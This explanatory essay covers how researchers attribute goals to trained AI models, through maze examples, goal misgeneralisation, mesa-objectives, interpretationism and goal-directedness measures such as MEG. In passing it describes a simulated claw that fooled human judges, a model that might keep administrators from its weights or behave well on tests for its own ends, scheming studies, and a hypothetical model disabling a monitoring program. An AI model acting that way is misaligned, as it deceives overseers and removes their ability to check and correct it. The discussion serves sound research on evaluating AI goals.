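# Attributing goals to trained AI models: behaviour, internal representation and what fixes a goal's content

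## What it means to say that a trained model has a goal

To attribute a goal to something is to say what it is trying to bring about. People attribute goals to one another and to animals, and researchers in artificial intelligence now attribute them to learned models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They say, for example, that a game-playing program is trying to get a high score, or that a chatbot is trying to win its user's approval. One could often check such a claim about a hand-written program by reading its code, but a learned model consists mostly of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers that training has adjusted little by little. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that knowing an agent's goals helps people explain and predict what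 it does, but that the field has no established method for attributing goals reliably.

Researchers can attribute a goal to a trained model by watching its behaviour and describing in their own terms what it seems to pursue, or by looking inside it for a state that functions as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call these approaches behavioural and mechanistic, and doubt that either can give an objective measurement. The two approaches can give different answers about the same system, even a very small one.

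### The mouse in the maze

An agent, drawn as a mouse, moves through a maze one square at a time. Its developers train it on many randomly generated mazes. The walls vary, but the top-right corner always holds a piece of cheese, the only yellow thing in the maze. The agent earns a point when it gets there, and by the end of training it gets there almost every time.

One could describe its goal as "reach the cheese", as "reach the yellow thing" or as "reach the corner". All three fit everything the agent has done so far, because in every training maze the cheese, the yellow thing and the corner are the same place. The descriptions part ways only in mazes of a kind the agent has never met:

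| Maze | "Reach the cheese" | "Reach the yellow thing" | "Reach the corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese in the top-right corner (training) | top right | top right | top right |
| Yellow cheese at the bottom left | bottom left | bottom left | top right |
| White cheese at the bottom left, yellow ball at the bottom right | bottom left | bottom right | top right |

The example combines two mazes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. For the first, they altered a standard maze game so that the cheese stayed in the upper right during training, and found that their agent kept heading for that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea for such a task to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who proposed it in 2019. The example's use of colour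 comes from the second maze, where the agent learned to find a yellow line and later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Combining the mazes gives three candidate goals instead of two.

### The machine-learning terms

A *policy* is the rule that selects the agent's next move based on its situation. The rule usually gives probabilities, with π(a | s) standing for the chance of action a in situation s. At a junction near the start, the mouse's policy might give 0.9 to "up" and 0.1 to "right". Running the policy from a starting square produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of squares and moves that an observer sees.

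A *reward* is the number by which training scores what the agent does. In the maze, the reward for arriving at square s could be

R_cheese(s) = 1 if the cheese lies on s, and 0 otherwise.

We could equally write R_yellow, which rewards reaching a yellow object, or R_corner, which rewards reaching the top-right square. The *training distribution* is the range of situations used in training, together with how often each one comes up; for the mouse, it is mazes with varying walls and yellow cheese in the top right. On that distribution, R_cheese, R_yellow and R_corner assign the same reward to any given square, so the scores from further training on the same mazes could never favour one of them over the others. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with doors. If every door in training is red,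 a reward for reaching a door and a reward for reaching something red are equivalent until the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

The agent contains a neural network. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input, so they change when the mouse takes a step or the cheese moves. Researchers looking for a goal inside a model often measure its activations.

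### The philosophical terms

Philosophers explain action by pairing *beliefs*, which are about how things are, with *desires*, which are about how the agent wants them to be. A person walks to the kitchen because she wants cheese and believes there is some in the fridge. If either the belief or the desire were different, she would do something else. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats an AI system's goals as the counterpart of desires and its models of the world as the counterpart of beliefs. Chalmers prefers to speak of goals and models partly because people can use these terms without deciding whether the system has a mind. On his account, a thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70, though it may have no desires in the ordinary sense.

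Suppose a researcher finds activity in the mouse's network that goes with "cheese" and "corner". That activity could register that the cheese is in the corner, or it could be part of what sends the mouse there. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. To identify a goal, a researcher therefore has to know which concepts are active, how they combine into a proposition (a claim that can be true or false), and whether the system treats that proposition as a fact or as something to bring about.

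Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. The mouse's goal could therefore be in both. Its tendency to seek cheese might be in the weights, even when the program isn't running, and the marker for the cheese's location in the current maze would be in the activations.

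*Content* is what a belief, a goal or a representation is about. The content of a road sign might be that the bridge is closed. If an activation in the mouse's network rises whenever the yellow cheese comes into view, its content could be cheese, yellowness or perhaps only a direction to move in.

*Grain* is how finely a description divides up the possible situations. "Get food" is coarse, "get cheese" is finer, and "get this piece of cheese and eat it now" is finer still. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this with a mouse in a grid. They ask whether any cheese would do, whether the mouse would still go for cheese it could only eat later, and which part it would run after if somebody separated the cheese from its proteins. More generally, they treat a goal as a list of propositions p₁, …, pₙ that the agent tries to make true. Adding another proposition, pₙ₊₁, makes a different and more demanding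 goal, as winning a tennis match within a set number of minutes differs from just winning it. They consider it far from trivial to tell which of the two goals a given system has.

A *refinement* of a goal description is a more specific description that agrees with the original in every situation the original covers. For example, the instruction "when yellow cheese lies in the top-right corner, go there" covers only the training mazes. "Reach the cheese", "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the corner" are all refinements of it, but they conflict with one another in some other mazes.

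### Four things that go by the name of the goal

In discussions of trained models, "the agent's goal" can mean at least four things. Hubinger and colleagues define technical terms for three of them, and refer to the other, what the designers want, simply as the programmers' intended goal.

The *training objective*, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, is the reward or loss that training uses to adjust the model. For the mouse, it is the formula the developers wrote, say R_cheese, which anyone with the code can read. But its influence is indirect because, as they point out, the model's output no longer depends on it once training ends. If the developers then deleted the reward function, the mouse would run through the maze exactly as before.

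The *intended task* is what the designers or users wanted. Perhaps the mouse is a prototype for a robot that finds food wherever it happens to be. The reward might express this badly. A programmer in a hurry, knowing that the cheese is always in the corner, could pay out the point for arriving at the top-right square and never check for cheese at all. The training objective is then R_corner, the intended task is still to find the cheese, and no score from training gives the mistake away. Something similar has happened outside thought experiments. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recount the case of a simulated claw that was supposed to learn to grab a ball, with human judges supplying the reward. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. (Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective"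 for the training reward itself. That does no harm where the reward says what its designers meant, but it leaves no word for the claw's predicament.)

The third candidate is the *pattern in the behaviour*, or what the system appears to an observer to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and define it more formally as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's behaviour and infers a reward under which that behaviour would make sense. Such a description makes no claim about the system's internal workings. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, and their definition requires no internal representation or desire. Descriptions that require so little can be uninformative.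 Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap.

Lastly, a goal can be a *state inside the system that guides its action*. Hubinger and colleagues call their version the mesa-objective. Their test is demanding because the model must search through possible outputs or plans and pick among them by a criterion that it explicitly represents. Ngo and colleagues require that a policy consistently choose what to do by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) requires that a goal in a language model be a state that comes before the action, persists during it, and can lead to different actions in different surroundings. These tests differ, so a model could pass one and fail another, or fail them all. For example, a network that had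 only learned the rule "go up if the way is open, otherwise go right" would reach the corner of many mazes without any internal representation of a corner or of cheese.

The designers' intention, the reward, the observed behaviour and the network's internal state can each suggest a different goal for the same model. Suppose the designers want a simulated mouse to find cheese, but the programmer rewards it for reaching the corner. In the first few test mazes, the mouse heads for whatever is yellow, so observers record its goal as "reach the yellow thing". The internal state that steers the mouse responds to the brightest patch on the screen, which has been yellow in every maze tried so far. Four competent people could describe the mouse's goal as "cheese", "the corner", "yellow things" and "brightness", and each would be reporting something true.

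Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy. Natural selection favoured our ancestors roughly according to how many surviving descendants they left, yet people who decide not to have children are not malfunctioning. What a creature is trying to do can therefore differ from what it was selected for.

### Why developers want to know

For most mazes it makes no difference which of the four we mean. The difference matters to developers because they release models into situations that nobody has tested. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the cheese-seeking networks and found activations that track the cheese's position in the maze. They give a similar reason for studying goals, which is that understanding what a system is pursuing helps people predict what it will do in a new context.

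If the walls of a maze are moved, a goal helps more than a record of past moves, because one can combine the goal with the new layout to work out a route. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), goals have two central properties. They control rational behaviour, and they can be combined with knowledge of the world and with other goals. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury has a joint goal. An observer can predict from it that she will train differently than if she only wanted to run the race, even without having seen her train.

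Attributing the wrong goal to a model leads to confident but wrong predictions. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can fail outside its training distribution. In capability misgeneralisation, it becomes incompetent, like a mouse that gets stuck behind an unfamiliar wall. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently pursues something its designers didn't intend, which can be worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and accumulated penalties.

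Guessing a language model's goals is harder than guessing an animal's, and the stakes are higher. Rajcic and Søgaard's counterpart to the mouse is a model that might be trying to keep administrators from accessing its weights. Arghal and colleagues worry that a system with the wrong goals could behave well on a test because doing so is useful to it, in which case the test would be poor evidence of what it does afterwards. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses at what drives an animal. There is no similar list for language models, since what drives them, if anything does, is still in dispute. A model that only produces text also takes no separate actions against which to check its words.

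### Three questions

Whether an outside description of a model's goal is good enough depends on where the model will be used. If a model controls a mouse and will only ever be run in mazes with yellow cheese in the top-right corner, we can say "it wants the cheese" and never go wrong. But if we plan to move the cheese, we may need a more or less detailed description, or more evidence for the one we have.

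Another question is whether the network's internal workings match the description. "Reach the cheese" uses a human category. The network may classify what is in the maze by that category, by colour, by position, or by some mixture that has no name in English, and it may do so differently in different mazes. A list of the squares the mouse visited is not enough to determine which.

Another question is whether a network's weights and activations alone could determine what its goal is. Suppose researchers knew all of them, and had found a state that responds to yellow patches and steers the mouse towards them. In this mouse's training, every yellow patch was a piece of cheese. An identical network might have been trained in mazes where every yellow patch was a lump of brass. If the first mouse's goal is to reach cheese and the second's is to reach brass, then something outside the network helps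 determine what its goal is about, a view philosophers call externalism. If both mice just have the goal of reaching yellow things, their different histories don't affect what the goal is, and a complete description of the network might be enough to identify it.

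## Reading goals off behaviour

One can attribute a goal to a system without looking inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of doing so, and distinguished three ways of predicting what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. From the *physical stance*, one predicts the computer's next move by tracing the currents through its circuits. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as its makers intended and derives the move from the program. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what is sensible given the beliefs it ought to have in its situation and the desires it ought to have given its purpose. In chess, this means assuming that the computer knows where the pieces are, wants to win and will find a good move. This prediction sometimes fails, but a person can make it in seconds.

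In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour rather than convenient fictions. He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars, which he had blurred with varying amounts of random noise. One could record such a picture dot by dot or describe it as "evenly spaced bars, with some dots wrong". If the second description is shorter than the full list of dots and still gets most of them right, the pattern is really in the picture, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact to settle which of them was right.

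### Starting from nothing

Donald Davidson and David Lewis each wrote a paper called "Radical Interpretation", about how someone could work out what a complete stranger believes, wants and means. In Davidson's paper (1973), the interpreter can observe only the stranger's behaviour and its circumstances, in particular which sentences the stranger accepts as true, and when. What people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean, so the interpreter can't discover either one separately. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent. He held that there are no facts about the stranger's beliefs and meanings beyond what a fully informed interpreter of this kind could find out.

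Lewis (1974) allowed more evidence. He started from all the physical facts about a man he named Karl, including those about his insides, and asked what beliefs, desires and meanings those facts determine. One of his constraints was that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does.

Davidson and Lewis both attribute attitudes by finding the best interpretation, but only Davidson restricts the interpreter to behaviour. This difference matters a great deal for a learned model. Two mouse-controlling networks could make the same moves in every possible maze but compute them differently. Davidson's interpreter would have the same evidence about both and would have to interpret them alike. Lewis's interpreter may also consult the weights and activations, so the difference in computation could affect the interpretation.

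### Interpretationism and language models

*Interpretationism* turns this method of finding out about attitudes into a claim about what it is to have them. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply it to language models. One can set out their case as an argument:

1. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.
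2. A hypothesis explains behaviour well if it does well enough, taken overall and compared with its rivals, on accuracy, on power (making predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently) and on tractability (how easily one can derive those predictions).
3. The hypothesis that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions does well enough on these criteria.
4. So language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

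The criteria in premise 2 exclude some tempting attributions. One could explain an apple's fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground, but nothing apart from the fall tells us when the apple has that desire, so the explanation has almost no power. If we attribute a desire for coffee to someone, however, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to decide whether to invite a friend to a café. People can also be wrong about which explanation is best. Someone might talk for an hour to ELIZA, an early chatbot, and become convinced that it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald reply that we can predict ELIZA's behaviour, including its mistakes, better by treating it as a lookup table.

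Premise 1 is the controversial philosophical claim. In its favour, people correctly attributed beliefs to one another long before they knew anything about neurons, and it seems that aliens with quite different insides could have beliefs too. The premise doesn't require a system to be conscious or very intelligent, and many interpretationists would say that fish have beliefs and desires. Philosophers who think that a belief or a goal must be a particular kind of internal state reject the premise, and they use their own examples of lookup tables to argue against it.

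Premise 3 depends on how models behave. Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is likely to be true of Lu. It might answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training data would explain this answer, but no one could easily use them to predict it. Anyone who supposes that the model believes Lu is a French history professor can predict most of the answer at once. Occasional lapses don't refute the premise, since speech errors and shivering don't show that people lack beliefs. If a model wrongly asserts that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still use that supposed belief to predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Pervasive lapses would matter, because on this view a model that contradicted itself on every topic would have no beliefs.

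Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. The crucial question for them is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They judge that behaviour in games suggests they are but doesn't establish it.

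That caution matters especially for goals. In the example of Lu, attributing a belief is useful for prediction, and attributing a desire would have to be useful in its own right. We would need to predict from the model's wants what it does in circumstances where a model with other wants would act differently. *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, a 2025 interpretationist paper by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, addresses that narrower question. A way to assess how good such a prediction is would also help.

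### Putting a number on it

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where *entropy* measures how random a choice is. The formula uses a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent supposedly prefers. The better a decision can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, the more goal-directed they count it with respect to that function.

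Their main example is a simpler mouse than ours. It stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end with equal probability. It sees where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. The computation has five steps:

1. Draw a causal model of the situation. Here the position of the cheese (S) influences the mouse's move (D), and both influence whether it gets the cheese (T).
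2. Choose which variable to treat as a decision, and choose a candidate utility function U. Here D is the decision, and U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For every average level of utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue U with every degree of competence, and they include no other assumptions about how the agents behave.
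4. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does. The score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the mouse's actual move, averaged over the mouse's behaviour.
5. Subtract the score that one would get by guessing at random.

In symbols, for an agent with policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

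Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 3, Pa_D is the set of direct causes of the decision (in this case, where the cheese is), and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the agent actually does, and the sum is over the agent's decisions if it makes several.

When there is only one decision, the policies from step 3 all have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

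where β is a "rationality parameter". If β is 0, the policy is random. As β grows, the policy chooses the better option more and more reliably.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The policy with that average also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = log 2, or about 0.69. That policy's prediction score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference is 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

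Trying other values shows why step 4 selects that policy:

| Predicted chance of going towards the cheese | Average log probability | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The mouse that succeeds four times in five scores 0.19, a little over a quarter of the maximum. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest that anyone who dislikes it could make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

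Letting β vary also keeps the result from depending on the scale of the utilities. If β were fixed at 1, doubling every utility would improve the prediction score of a perfectly reliable mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although assigning cheese a utility of 2 instead of 1 isn't a different desire. When β can vary, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the result unchanged. For longer tasks such as a maze, the procedure finds the policies by working backwards from the final step. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, since more decisions provide more opportunities for evidence.

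### The candidate goal is an input

The 0.19 is a score for a utility function for cheese, which the person doing the measuring chose before the calculation, not a goal found by the procedure. They could have used the same formula to get a score for warmth or light. Even a high score doesn't exclude other candidates, since several goals can fit the same behaviour.

When we don't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. But someone still has to choose the class, or at least the variables that the functions may depend on, and the score depends heavily on that choice. If we allow utility functions over an agent's own actions, any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, because we can always say that it wanted to do just what it did. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the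 text it outputs would therefore tell us little. If we instead leave out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

They tried both versions in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a goal in the top right corner. When the goal was a single square, an agent that played perfectly scored 37.8 for the reward function it was optimising. Enlarging the goal to three squares lowered this score to 16.8, because more policies now did well and doing well was therefore weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. The version that searched for a utility function gave 34.3 for the small goal and 33.6 for the larger one. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked like the skilful pursuit of those squares alone. A narrower goal thus predicted the agent's behaviour better than the reward its designers had written,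 even though the agent was optimising that reward perfectly.

The measure also depends on which situations one observes the agent in. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ on the first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid. One also can't calculate the score from recordings alone, because the procedure has to run other policies in the same environment for comparison.

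### Unwilling or unable

A low score may also reflect poor ability rather than a weak goal. The mouse that misses the cheese one time in five may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of direction. Arghal and colleagues describe capability as a possible confounder for behavioural measures in general, since an agent that keeps failing may be trying as hard as it can.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They ask how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal. Their formula is

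GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. A random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model's towers average 16 cm. If its measuring skills are good enough to average 16.5 cm, its score is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If they are only good enough for 16 cm, its score is 1, even though a better measurer would have built a taller tower.

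The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues break each task into parts and test the parts separately. In the tower task, the model doesn't know the heights of the blocks, which lie between 5 and 10 cm, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each reading has a random error of about 10% of the height, and the model is told that repeated measurements help. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. To find how well the model would do in the tower task if it fully used its abilities, the experimenters record its errors in this test, add errors of that size to the true heights in 10,000 simulated rounds, and calculate how tall a tower it would build if it chose blocks by those estimates.

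They used three other tasks. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close to equal as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers. During this task, 20% of its actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

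Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. These two also scored very high on the task with interruptions, though no model completed it perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when building was the whole task, but did no better than the others on the larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

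To test whether the models get worse as a conversation becomes longer, the experimenters took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. These models generally did better this way than when they faced the whole task at once, so length was not the full explanation.

It's less clear that the remaining gap is due to unwillingness. The method assumes that a model understands how the parts fit together. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did, although on the three tasks with two towers they needed a nudge to look beyond their first idea. Developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring after one reading might be pursuing brevity single-mindedly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. Their method also takes the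 candidate goal as an input, and a model that scores low for that goal could still score high for another.

### Three awkward cases

Rajcic and Søgaard test these definitions on cases in which success and failure look the same. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would make every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

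The formula, however, gives every mouse in that grid a MEG of 0. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, all policies have the same average utility, and the most random policy with that average is plain guessing. The only π′ available in step 3 is therefore the random policy, and step 5 subtracts its score from itself. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That's true, but 0 is also the lowest score on the scale. The more troubling consequence is that a mouse searching frantically for cheese gets the same score as one that is asleep. MacDermott and colleagues regard the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. We would have to put the mouse in a grid that has cheese to get such evidence.

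In another case, a stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so random and optimal behaviour again coincide. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the same result may deal with this. If the stone has just one option, the maximum score is log 1, which is 0. But suppose a careless modeller gives the stone three options (go left, go right and stay) and a utility function that rewards staying. The stone stays every time, which is the only optimal policy, so it gets the maximum score of log 3. The modeller can't learn from the formula that the stone never had those options.

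In the last case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict now depends on how we set up the model, since the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. The setup doesn't affect the score for the goal of ending up in the black hole, which is still 0 because every policy has the same average utility. But if the modeller counts falling in from the left and falling in from the right as separate outcomes, a mouse that always goes left gets a high score for wanting to fall in from the left.

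They also suggest that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid such cases by accounting for the agent's limited abilities. But when an agent can do no better than chance, the formula's numerator and denominator are both 0, so the result is undefined. An undefined result may be appropriate for a stone, but it doesn't help with the frantic mouse.

A more practical difficulty arises when two mice compete for the cheese. Mouse A's best move depends on what mouse B will do, which depends on what B expects A to do. If A walks away from the cheese, B must decide whether A is bluffing or just has a bad sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods for solving such problems need strong assumptions about what each agent knows, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limitation is more serious than the problem with the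 stone, because most AI systems that people worry about will interact with people and other AI systems.

### A property of the system, or a fit with a model?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Under the intentional stance, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A measurement based on that stance therefore shows how well a system fits a chosen modelling framework rather than an underlying property of the system.

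This is clearly right in part, because the 0.19 depended on a choice of variables, a utility function and a range of situations. Without these, the statement "This model has a goal-directedness of 0.19" is incomplete, just as "this train is moving at 100 km/h" is incomplete until we say relative to what. That doesn't make the complete statement subjective. Once two people agree on all three, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, and a mouse that went towards the cheese half the time would have scored 0 whether or not they liked the hypothesis. Similarly, Dennett's bars are in the picture even though picking them out requires a certain way of describing the dots.

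How far the conclusion applies also depends on what a goal is. If a goal is an internal state that causes behaviour, a measure of fit is at best indirect evidence of it. Interpretationists think that having a goal just is fitting a description of this kind well enough, so on their view someone who measures fit may still be measuring whether the model has the goal.

Some evidence also suggests that these scores reflect something about the systems. The eight language models ranked in roughly the same order on all four block tasks. The order was similar, with a few exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues counted how many measurements a model took before settling on a height, or measured how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. If the scores depended only on the framework, one would not expect the rankings to agree across tasks. But all the tasks involved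 stacking blocks in a single simulated world, and the experimenters themselves say that one would want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Rajcic and Søgaard would still accept the measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

Researchers disagree about whether looking inside a model would work better. MacDermott and colleagues expect that understanding a network's algorithm could show which variables it is directed towards, in a way that holds up in new situations, but in 2024 they thought this was still a distant prospect. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods for finding beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models are too fragile to give the results researchers want.

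### Controls

MEG's formula subtracts what one could have predicted by guessing, and the block-stacking study's formula compares what a model achieved with what it could have achieved. Much of the evidence that AI systems have hidden goals lacks such a comparison. In studies of *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that developers or users would not approve of, researchers often place a language model in a story in which it could deceive someone, and then read its written reasoning.

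In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare studies of scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too ready to see human traits in their subjects, and that studies of scheming risk repeating these mistakes, partly because their controls are weak. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object that reading reasoning logs by hand is subjective, and that it's hard to know how often such behaviour would occur outside the experiment or whether it would harm anyone. They would rather watch agents act in realistic simulations, although they admit that it's difficult to simulate how people will use them in future.

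Suppose a model switches off a monitoring program after reading that the program will stop it from finishing its task. Before concluding that the model did this to escape monitoring, we would want to know how often it switches off the same program when the program doesn't threaten the task. If it does so just as often, the threat doesn't explain its behaviour. We would also want to know how often it switches off a different program that is equally in the way but monitors nothing. If it does that just as often too, the goal of removing obstacles predicts its behaviour as well as the goal of avoiding being watched.

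## What behaviour leaves undetermined

A control can separate two candidate goals only if they predict different behaviour somewhere in the experiment. In the mouse's training mazes, "reach the cheese", "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the corner" all predict the same behaviour. Suppose the mouse gets to the top-right square in 98 of 100 training mazes. It earns 98 points under each of R_cheese, R_yellow and R_corner. Any score calculated from the mouse's moves and the reward on each square, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, is therefore the same for all three. Testing the model on mazes held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem either, if the same program generated them.

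An observer who starts out favouring one candidate will not learn anything from these mazes. By Bayes' rule, for a trajectory τ,

P(cheese | τ) / P(corner | τ) = [P(τ | cheese) / P(τ | corner)] × [P(cheese) / P(corner)].

In a training maze, a mouse that pursues the cheese and an equally skilled mouse that pursues the corner are equally likely to take any given route, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the observer initially thought the mouse was three times as likely to be pursuing the cheese as the corner, she will still think so however many training mazes she watches.

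### Many rewards, one policy

The mazes were rigged to produce this coincidence, but inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult even without one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal, and drew attention to how many there are. By their theorem, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

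(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each square, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. P_π gives the probability of moving from each square to each other square under the policy, P_a gives the same probabilities when the agent takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each square, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows the policy. The inequality therefore holds when, from every square, the policy's next move leads to at least as much value as any other move.

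A mouse at a junction can move to a square on the left or a square on the right, and it will stay in the one it chooses. If it goes right, we can infer only that the reward on the right is at least as high as the reward on the left. Rewards of 1 on the right and 0 on the left would fit, but so would 100 and 0, or 6 and 5. Even 0 and 0 would fit, since both choices would then be equally good.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the observer supplies the preference for a large margin. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, point out that rewards which explain the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new environment, so anyone who wants to reproduce the behaviour there needs a further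 criterion.

### What an experimenter could recover

An observer who can design environments can learn much more. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set aside superficial differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what is optimal in any environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) are therefore the same incentives. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. The three maze goals have this second problem.

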